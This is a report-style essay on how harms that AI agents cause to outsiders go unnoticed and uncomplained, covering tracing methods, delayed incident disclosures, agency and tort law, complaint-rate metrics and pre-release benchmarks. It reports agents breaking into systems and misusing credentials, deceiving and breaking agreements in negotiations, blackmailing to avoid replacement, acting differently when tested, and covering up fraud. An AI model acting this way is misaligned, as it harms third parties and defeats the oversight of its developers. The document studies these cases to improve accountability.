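A user who dislikes an answer can press a thumbs-down button next to it, but an outsider has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI agent caused it, find out whose agent it was, find somewhere to complain and persuade whoever receives the complaint. Suppose half of victims notice, 40% of those recognise an agent, a fifth of those trace it, half of those find a channel and half of those persuade someone. Out of 1,000 victims, ten would complain successfully. Even if every victim who recognised an agent could trace it, only 50 would succeed.

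These percentages are invented, but they show how several moderate obstacles can combine into a large one. In the ten-candidate model with ρ = −0.5, a developer that weighed only the 1% of harm it heard about would reduce outsiders' expected loss from 0.77 to 0.76.

### Where complaints get lost

Some victims never notice the harm. For example, a woman whose brother doesn't ring to apologise can't know that a chatbot told him he was right. Others notice the harm but don't know that an AI was involved, such as a restaurant left with an empty table or a widower who believes he was writing to a person.

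Tracing an agent to its developer is hard even for experts. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing it. OpenAI separately found odd activity in one of its own evaluations. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, so the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

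A victim who knows the owner or the developer still needs somewhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for such channels in 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks). They chose documents that described how an agent acts in enough detail to analyse. One person coded whether each document clearly showed a given feature, partly showed it, left it unclear or showed that it was absent.

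| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause for checking before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

Thirty documents acknowledged that agents affect other people, but they rarely described a way to notify those people or let them object. The only clear way to raise a challenge appeared in general work on designing AI that people can contest, not in a description of a working agent. A feedback form counted as a way to raise a challenge only if the document also described how somebody would review the submissions.

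The study measures only what documents disclose, and some of the companies behind them may have good complaints desks that the documents don't mention. There is little reason to describe one in a research paper about a coding agent. The sample was not random, and no second person checked how the documents were coded. But outsiders have only public information to go on, so a complaints desk they can't find isn't much help to them.

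Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each important action a reference number that an affected person can quote. That person would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get the action corrected. An agent's email could carry the number at the bottom. This would spare the recipient most of the work of finding out who is responsible, without exposing the owner's other records.

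Persuading the developer can be the last obstacle. The names agents used on DseWiki did not prove that OpenAI was running those agents. In the stalking case, the two sides disagree about how quickly OpenAI responded.

### Tracing an agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find an agent's owner. The victim can see what the agent does but not whose account it runs on. The company that hosts the model has the account records but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. The proposed method links the agent's actions to an account by planting something distinctive for the agent to read.

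Suppose an agent is harassing people by email. A victim reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body replies to the agent with an invented reference code and notes the time. It then asks AI companies to search their records from around that time for the code. The company that finds it can warn or suspend the account, or identify the owner if the law requires it. Nobody outside the company sees unrelated conversations.

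In tests where the owner wasn't trying to hide, the method recovered every code planted in conversations and in the web pages of hacking exercises. Codes on ordinary web pages sometimes disappeared when software summarised the page before the agent's model read it.

An owner who wants to hide can strip out such codes, so the paper also tests planting a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic. At one setting, this identified 96.4% of marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were under way, about 150 would match by mistake. A stricter setting would cut that to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Staff would therefore have to review the matches before suspending anyone. Deliberate evasion lowered the success rate further, in some cases by a lot, though it also tended to make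 the agent worse at its job.

The researchers used artificial conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises rather than an AI company's real records. The method also can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. The authorised body generally has to reach the agent while it is still active, so the method suits a long email campaign better than a single cancelled gym booking.

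Investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from several organisations, but each case takes a lot of work. An easier search would help most with harms too small to justify that work now, if the authorised body is willing to take such cases.

### Months between the harm and the notice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later.

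The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks after that. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, and that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

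The known damage was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese did not believe at that stage that the model had accessed personal information, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The case got so much attention largely because the victim was a government. The teacher whose chemistry wiki the agents edited probably can't complain directly to Altman, as a prime minister can.

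The table compares this delay with three others. The dates for the cryptocurrency payment come from Forlini. Fortune reported in October that Philadelphia police called the delay over the false tip "unacceptable".

| Case | Start | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's undressing feature | 29 December 2025 | X first restricted it on 9 January | 11 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Anthropic detected and reported it | About two months |
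| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI discovered it in September | At least 67 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 84 days |

Grok's images appeared in public under the product's own name, so victims could skip most of the steps. In the other three cases, outsiders could learn of the incident only from the developer, which first had to find it in its own records. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of which happened in May or June and came to light months later. That week it disclosed four from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

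OpenAI's automated grading didn't reliably catch such conduct either. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the grading model marked some of the resulting answers correct.

Delays may be getting shorter. OpenAI published its most recent incident, from 6 October, within ten days. But that incident involved a model OpenAI itself uses as a grader, which is probably easier to monitor than an agent working for a customer.

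### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long taken outsiders into account. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that it deals with a principal, an agent and the third party the agent does business with. Computer science usually models only the agent and the person who gives it a goal.

Without rules to protect third parties, a principal could keep the good deals an agent made and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe how the law prevents this. If an agent has authority and names its principal, the contract binds the principal. If the agent hides the principal's identity or existence, the third party can hold the agent to the contract as well, which gives human agents a good reason to say whom they represent.

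That incentive doesn't work on software, which has no money to lose and can't be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses business and may only be able to seek compensation from the bot's developer, if it can identify the developer. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they work for as part of being honest, and suggest that courts may hold developers liable for failing to do so.

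They are more optimistic about ordinary online shopping, because shops normally require a card or other guarantee of payment before accepting an order. This protects sellers who are owed money, but not people who receive unwanted emails or restaurants that take free reservations.

Most of the outsiders in this report's earlier cases had no contract with the agent's owner, so they would usually have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but a program is not legally an employee, so the victim typically has to show that a person or company was careless or supplied a defective product. The user may say that nobody asked for the harmful act, the business that deployed the agent may blame the model, and the developer may blame how others set up the model. Courts have not settled how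 to divide responsibility among them.

Complaining is easier when it is obvious which company owns the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer service chatbot gave wrong fare information to a passenger, who knew which company to pursue. Suzanne Adams's estate could sue OpenAI partly because her son had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT. Most people harmed by someone else's conversation with a chatbot have no such evidence.

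Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit. At $20 an hour, the 30 seconds a recipient spends on an unwanted email is worth about 17 cents. If 25,000 people receive it, they lose about $4,200 in total, but none has a reason to hire a lawyer.

The threat of lawsuits can still lead a company to set up a complaints system. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system that included alerts about counterfeit goods, although no law required it. That system helped eBay win a case brought by the jeweller Tiffany, an outsider to the sales of fake jewellery. But Tiffany's complaints were harder to ignore than those of an individual with a full inbox, because Tiffany had lawyers and a trademark to defend.

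### What developers have to report

Reporting duties could help victims who never notice the harm or can't trace it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

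The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it would not have shortened the weeks or months that OpenAI took to discover most of its June incidents. The company also reports to the authorities, not to the public, and a victim may hear nothing unless an official tells them.

The word "serious" probably excludes most small harms, even when they add up. The messaging agent in the earlier example took up 833 hours of other people's time a week, but no recipient lost more than a few minutes. A company could let this continue for a year without any one event that it clearly had to report.

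American state laws seem to be narrower. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. The California act, as enacted in 2025, focuses on incidents involving death, bodily injury or a risk of catastrophe. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the takeover of DseWiki. If he is right, they are even less likely to cover a few unwanted emails or a lost place in a gym class.

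OpenAI's own rules fill part of this gap. The company had treated the wiki episode as a research finding rather than an incident with security consequences for a third party, and had not announced it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after outside researchers published their account. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour. It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

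The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports. Most concerned OpenAI's control over its models, including one about a model that left itself notes about not being subservient. At least two also involved outside systems. In one, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for a California county's earnings figures. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded them to public websites.

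Misalignment is also a narrower category than harm to outsiders, because it covers only agents that do something their developer did not want. That may exclude an agent that sends thousands of polite sales emails on its owner's instructions, or a chatbot that helps a user win an unfair argument. A company could publish every case of misalignment it found and still leave out much of the harm that its satisfied users cause.

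### Why the number of victims matters

One complaint can be enough for a developer to fix a fault. If each victim has a 1% chance of getting through, a fault that harms 1,000 people will almost certainly produce at least one successful complaint, while one that harms ten people has about a 10% chance. AkiraBot had spammed more than 80,000 websites, and a single report was enough to stop it from using OpenAI's models.

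This is the best version of the objection, and it holds for large, visible harms that people can trace to a product. The same fault has to affect many people recognisably, and at least one of them needs the skill or influence to pursue it. Politicians can then act for victims who never complained, though usually later. The EU's ban on apps that undress people in photographs began to apply 11 months after Grok's feature appeared.

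A million chatbot conversations about family quarrels may not produce one complaint that a developer can use. Each quarrel involves a different absent relative, who seldom knows about the chatbot, and the advice looks reasonable unless someone hears the other side. Jobs that were never offered and programming questions that were never answered are even harder to report, because no one can say which graduate would have been hired or which reader would have found an answer.

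The complaints that do reach a developer are a poor guide to how much harm there is. Journalists, governments and large companies are overrepresented among those whose complaints arrive. Ten complaints could come from a group of 20 victims or 1,000, depending on how many knew whom to contact.

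## Tests and measurements that count people who are not users

Ten complaints about an AI agent are hard to interpret without knowing how many people it dealt with and how many victims gave up on complaining. Mailbox providers and card networks have long had a partial solution. They make complaining easy, divide the number of complaints by the number of messages or payments, and penalise senders and merchants whose rates are too high. This rate is a recipient-side metric because it is based on complaints from the people on the receiving end.

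### Spam reports and disputed payments

According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders should keep the share of messages that Gmail recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender. At 5,000 messages a day, the two limits are five and 15 spam reports. Above 0.1%, fewer of the sender's messages reach the inbox. Above 0.3%, Google also stops helping with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Yahoo has the same 0.3% limit, according to the email company Palisade, and Yahoo says it may delay mail from domains that attract many complaints.

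Under these limits, spam reports can reduce a sender's future sales. The sales agent in the earlier example broke even when one recipient in 25,000 bought a $25 service, however much time the others lost. If 75 of the 25,000 report the message as spam, the complaint rate is 0.3%, and the next batch is more likely to land in spam folders, where it will sell very little.

Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that the spam rate covers only messages that reached the inbox. If Gmail already diverts nearly all of a spammer's mail, few people see it, and the rate can drop to zero. Google therefore also rates senders' reputations based on their history. To protect recipients' privacy, it may leave out days when a sender's volume is low. An agent that sends 30 emails a day for one person would probably never appear in the figures, although a million such agents would send 30 million a day.

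Card networks count disputed payments. A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment, or never received the goods, can ask the bank to take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Some of these people are the merchant's own customers, but the owner of a stolen card number took no part in the sale. For payments made without presenting a card, Visa (2025) calculates

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

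In April 2026, Visa's limit on a merchant's fraud reports and disputes as a share of its payments fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in North America, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, by the payment company Checkout.com, gives the charge as $8 per case, so 1,500 cases cost $12,000. A merchant with 10,000 payments a month could have 14% of them disputed without reaching 1,500 cases. But Visa also sets limits of 0.5% and 0.7% for acquirers, the banks that connect merchants to the network, across all the merchants they serve. An acquirer therefore has a reason to act against a bad merchant that is too small for Visa's merchant limit.

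Mastercard's fines for excessive chargebacks rise the longer a merchant stays over the limit. J.P. Morgan's *MasterCard Excessive Chargeback Program Guide* (2019) lists a fine of $1,000 for the second month above 100 chargebacks and 1.5% of sales, rising to $100,000 a month from the nineteenth month. The process is faster for outright scams, where an acquirer has had 72 hours to investigate a flagged merchant since July 2026 and must close the account immediately if it confirms a scam, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargebacks Knowledge Guide*.

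### A complaint rate for AI agents

The table compares these two systems with one that a restaurant booking platform could run for AI agents.

| | Gmail | Visa | Agent bookings (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a complaint | Recipient reports spam | Cardholder disputes a payment, or a bank reports fraud | Restaurant reports that nobody came |
| What it is divided by | Messages that reached inboxes | Settled payments | Bookings made by agents |
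| Who can cut access | Gmail | The merchant's acquirer | The booking platform |

The booking platform would first have to know which bookings came from agents and who was responsible for them. Bulk senders must authenticate their email, but an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so the platform sees only the user. *Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes credentials that would let the other party check who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. Each credential would be short-lived, specific to a task and revocable by the issuer at any time. A draft US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would have the federal standards agency develop something similar, but the draft doesn't yet require developers to use it. Spammers won't volunteer for such a scheme, so it works only if platforms turn away agents without credentials. Turning them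 away would also make it harder to use an agent anonymously for good reasons, such as contacting a journalist.

The platform also has to decide whose complaints to add together. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* describes how a bad seller can go unnoticed among small sellers who share one merchant account. From April 2027 Mastercard will assess such sellers separately where it can identify them from its data. Agent platforms could have the same problem. Suppose 100 agents on one platform each send 1,000 emails, and 5% of one agent's recipients report it while nobody reports the others. The platform's overall rate is 0.05%, well within Gmail's limits. Measuring each agent separately would expose the bad one, but a spammer could then split a campaign among many agents. The agents on DseWiki used more than 3,700 names. The platform therefore needs to total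 complaints for each owner as well as for each agent.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. If an agent receives 100 complaints over a million tasks, its complaint rate is 0.01%. If only 10,000 of those tasks involved contacting anyone, the rate that matters to outsiders is 1%. A developer can count the contacts from its logs but usually doesn't receive the complaints. A booking platform has records of both.

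Gmail acts on spam reports because the recipients are its own users, which makes the reports a user-side metric for Gmail even though they are a recipient-side metric for the sender. Complaint rates therefore suit harms that pass through a company whose customers are the victims. They don't suit the family quarrel, because no such company stands between the chatbot's user and the sister.

A ban also has to last. Mastercard's *SPME Manual* requires acquirers to check new merchants against a shared list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. A similar list shared by AI companies might have stopped the reseller who regained access to Claude within days of a ban from moving to another company's model. But one mistaken entry could shut an innocent person out of every major model.

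For harms that people do report, complaint rates avoid the problem that made A/B tests cancel out spillovers, because each report identifies a message and the developer knows which version sent it. Distinguishing a spam rate of 0.3% from one of 0.1% takes about 8,000 messages from each version, by the usual statistical standards. The new agent in the regional example sent that many extra messages in less than a day, while detecting the lost time took about 250 regions in each group. This comparison can't detect harm that builds up across senders, such as the fortieth email to the same professor.

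### Tests before release

Complaints arrive after the harm, so developers also need tests they can run before release. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates "safe success", where the agent completes the task without causing a specified harm, from "harmful success", where it completes the task but causes the harm. If one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but causes harm in 30 of those 80, and another completes 60 without causing harm, the first has higher task accuracy but fewer safe successes, 50 to 60.

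*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends unrequested invitations to people at another company. The researchers listed in advance the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked 11 models' actions against that list. Models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those changes were visible to people outside the workplace.

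| Model | Reached the goal | Made an unauthorised change | Change visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Across the 11 models, the correlation between reaching the goal and making unauthorised changes that outsiders could see is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A developer therefore couldn't have used task success to find the models that avoided such changes.

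The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, but this partly reflects how it scored ambiguous requests. If two emails fitted the user's description, it counted a violation whenever the agent acted before asking which one the user meant, even if the agent chose correctly. The rate was 4.1% on requests with only one reasonable meaning.

Other tests put the agent opposite somebody with competing interests. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, a simulated user stayed in contact with the agent, and in others the agent had only written instructions. With a user present, the payout to the user's side was 13.7% higher on average. The share of agents that misbehaved toward the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers or misstating an earlier offer,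 rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer negotiations explained about a third of that increase. Even a user who only replied "I'll leave it to you" raised the share to 3.7%, with no gain in payout. Tests that leave out the user may underestimate how often agents mistreat other people in practice.

Misbehaviour had practically no correlation with the agent's payout in these negotiations. But it was profitable in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), where agents made agreements and then chose whether to keep them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a reference agent designed to cooperate, by breaking agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 55.6% of suppliers' breaches and 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate. A developer that selected agents for profit in this setting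 would therefore favour agents that break agreements.

An agent can notice some harms only by connecting two facts. *SEAM* (2026) gives computer-use agents ordinary requests that become dangerous when combined with information on another screen. For example, an agent might order lunch for a team after seeing a colleague's allergy in one place and the ingredients in another. A refusal test would miss this kind of harm because neither the request nor either fact looks harmful alone.

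Averaging a test's scores can hide a low score on one of them. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose rating agents on five ethical dimensions, including honesty toward users and third parties, and taking a weighted average. They have not yet tried the scheme on real agents. Honesty has a weight of 20%, so an agent that lied constantly but did perfectly on the other four dimensions could still score eight out of ten. Setting a minimum score for each dimension would prevent this, as would reporting honesty toward third parties separately.

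### Tests that look like tests

As the vending-machine tests suggested, models may act differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and had the means to blackmail an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation to be real and 6.5% of those where it judged it to be a test. The gap is large, though the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways because the model sorted them itself.

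More realistic tests can reduce suspicion, but they can also put real outsiders at risk. Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions outside the test in 19 of 122 cases. These actions included attempts to deceive real people.

System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, have covered harm to outsiders mostly as misuse, for example by reporting how often a model refuses to help with weapons or fraud. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 also described what the model did when it discovered serious wrongdoing by its own users. If it had broad access and instructions to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. But laboratory results like these don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. According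 to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the field first needs to measure harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment.

### Databases, usage studies and surveys

Incident databases cover harm across society. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, work mainly from news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor uses software to search the news. Both therefore depend on journalists learning of the harm. The takeover of DseWiki went unreported in the news for months, and in a database that counts incidents it is one entry whether the agents made ten posts or 17,000. These databases also don't record how much people use AI, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of incidents per use.

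Better harm categories in incident databases would help show which harms go unreported. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, has one category for damage to reputations and relationships and another for damage to the information environment. An incident database that used these categories would probably have very few entries about family quarrels, which would be a sign that it misses such cases, not that AI systems give good advice about them.

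Usage studies rely on data from AI developers. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude conversations by work task and by whether people delegate the task or work on it with the model. It can show that translation is a common use, but not what happened to a translator who lost the work, and it doesn't cover other companies' models. Such data are more useful when researchers combine them with records about other people, such as the payrolls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

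A survey can reach people who have never used AI, but they can report only the harm they noticed. Surveys also measure common harms better than rare ones. If 30% of adults had received an unwanted email that they knew came from an agent, a random sample of 2,000 would measure that share to within about two percentage points. If one adult in 10,000 had lost their savings to an agent, the same sample would have an 82% chance of including no victims.

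### Which losses count

Each of these instruments needs a rule for what counts as harm, because a complaint alone isn't enough to establish it. A bakery may lose customers because a rival's chatbot wrote a better advertisement. A politician may lose votes because of an accurate article written with AI, and a car seller may get $500 less because the buyer's agent bargained well. All three might complain if they had a feedback button, but penalising the AI systems for these losses would discourage competition, criticism and bargaining.

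Pan and colleagues judge misconduct by the agent's methods. In a game where two sides divide $100, having a user raised a side's payout by about 26%. Once the two sides agree, every extra dollar for one comes from the other. Pan and colleagues count inventing rival buyers as misconduct, but not the other side's loss itself.

Exaggeration is harder to classify. One user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17.4% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.9% without one. Pan and colleagues class this as a bargaining strategy, and many people who haggle would agree. Counting it as dishonesty would have at least tripled the rate of misconduct with a user present.

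*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests whether an agent had permission to act, which a program can check without deciding what is harmful. Because the permission comes from the user, an agent passes if it sends a cruel email at the user's request and fails if it warns a stranger about a security flaw without asking the user. This rule would have caught the cancelled gym booking, but not a fraud that the user requested.

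Tests can also measure what outsiders are still able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one person while a bystander shared the same small map. The bystander lost control over their own situation in between 27% and 96% of the maps, depending on the assistant's goal and abilities. This measure is useful for comparing assistants, but it would be far too strict as a pass-or-fail rule, since helping one person through a crowded room nearly always gets in somebody's way.

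A workable rule probably has to distinguish between kinds of loss. Lies, broken agreements and break-ins should count even when the loss is small. Unsolicited messages and abandoned bookings should count once there are more of them than most recipients accept. Losses from fair competition should be counted separately, so that governments can decide whether to help displaced workers and developers don't have to train agents to compete less.

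*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that a complete account would subtract the benefits to outsiders from the costs. That makes sense for burdens but less sense for wrongs. An agent that cheats one person out of $1,000 has committed fraud, even if it also saves ten others $150 each and so produces a net gain of $500.

### What it costs to weigh outsiders more

Giving more weight to outsiders will make agents refuse more often, and some of those refusals will be mistakes. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, warns against treating an unhelpful answer as "automatically safe". A tenant whose agent won't write a firm letter to a landlord is worse off, and so are other tenants if the landlord's bad conduct continues.

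Protecting outsiders can also require monitoring users. A developer can't tell whether advice is unfair to a user's sister without examining a private conversation about her. Mistakes do more harm if agents report suspected crimes, because being reported to the police is much worse than being refused help. Like the scam detector in the earlier example, such an agent would probably flag far more innocent users than guilty ones.

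Developers don't seem to have settled whether a model should secretly report illegal activity to the authorities. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) discusses a set of tests by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, two of which check whether a model does this. The paper points out that the tests don't specify which behaviour is correct.

A company whose model writes letters for hundreds of millions of people gains a good deal of power if it can decide that a criticised politician's interests outweigh the writer's. It may also confuse outsiders' interests with its own. Relying on complaint rates held by mailbox providers and booking platforms would spread that power more widely than building the judgement into one company's model.

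### Loyalty within the law

These drawbacks are the best argument for a simpler rule, under which an agent does whatever its user wants within the law. Legislators would decide what people owe to strangers, and voters can remove legislators but not the staff who train a model. Users would also know whose side their agent was on. Clients tell their lawyers the truth because their lawyers are on their side, and a user who suspects that an agent is weighing everyone else's interests has reason to hide things from it. In a negotiation, the other side can have a loyal agent too.

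Smith and colleagues make a related case for a legal duty of loyalty on developers and the companies that deploy agents. They worry mainly that these companies will favour themselves, for example when an AI travel agent books a more expensive hotel that pays its operator a commission. They would require companies to disclose such arrangements, and forbid them to steer users toward their own products in ways that materially harm the user. The duty would apply only within the task the user has delegated, and Smith and colleagues suggest starting with fields such as health and finance.

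A duty like this is compatible with protecting outsiders, because it settles conflicts between the user and the company and does not require an agent to deceive a third party. Human professionals work under both kinds of duty. A lawyer, for example, must serve the client but may not lie to the court. Anthropic's guidance uses the analogy of a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

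The stricter position, that the law should be the agent's only limit, is weaker. Laws have never been the only check on petty dishonesty, because many human assistants refuse to take part in it. In the die-roll experiments, people were much less willing than GPT-4 to cheat when told to. If agents replace reluctant people, the same laws will prevent less dishonesty. Enforcement also depends on victims finding the person responsible, which victims of agents often can't do. And the argument that everyone can have a loyal agent fails for a wiki moderator with 17,000 posts to delete, or a sister who doesn't know that the conversation took place.

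AI agents also don't automatically stay within the law. *I must delete the evidence* put agents in situations where a company's interests conflicted with the law, and some of the agents covered up fraud and violent crime. Even the narrower rule of obeying the law therefore needs its own training and tests.

It is reasonable to let the user choose the goal and to limit the agent's methods. The agent can try for the lowest price, argue one side of a dispute or write the harshest accurate review, but it doesn't lie, break agreements or use access that nobody gave it. The guidance for Claude also holds actions the model chooses for itself to a higher standard than actions a user requests. This helps with cases like the gym, where Andrew asked to move up a waitlist and the agent chose on its own to cancel a stranger's place.
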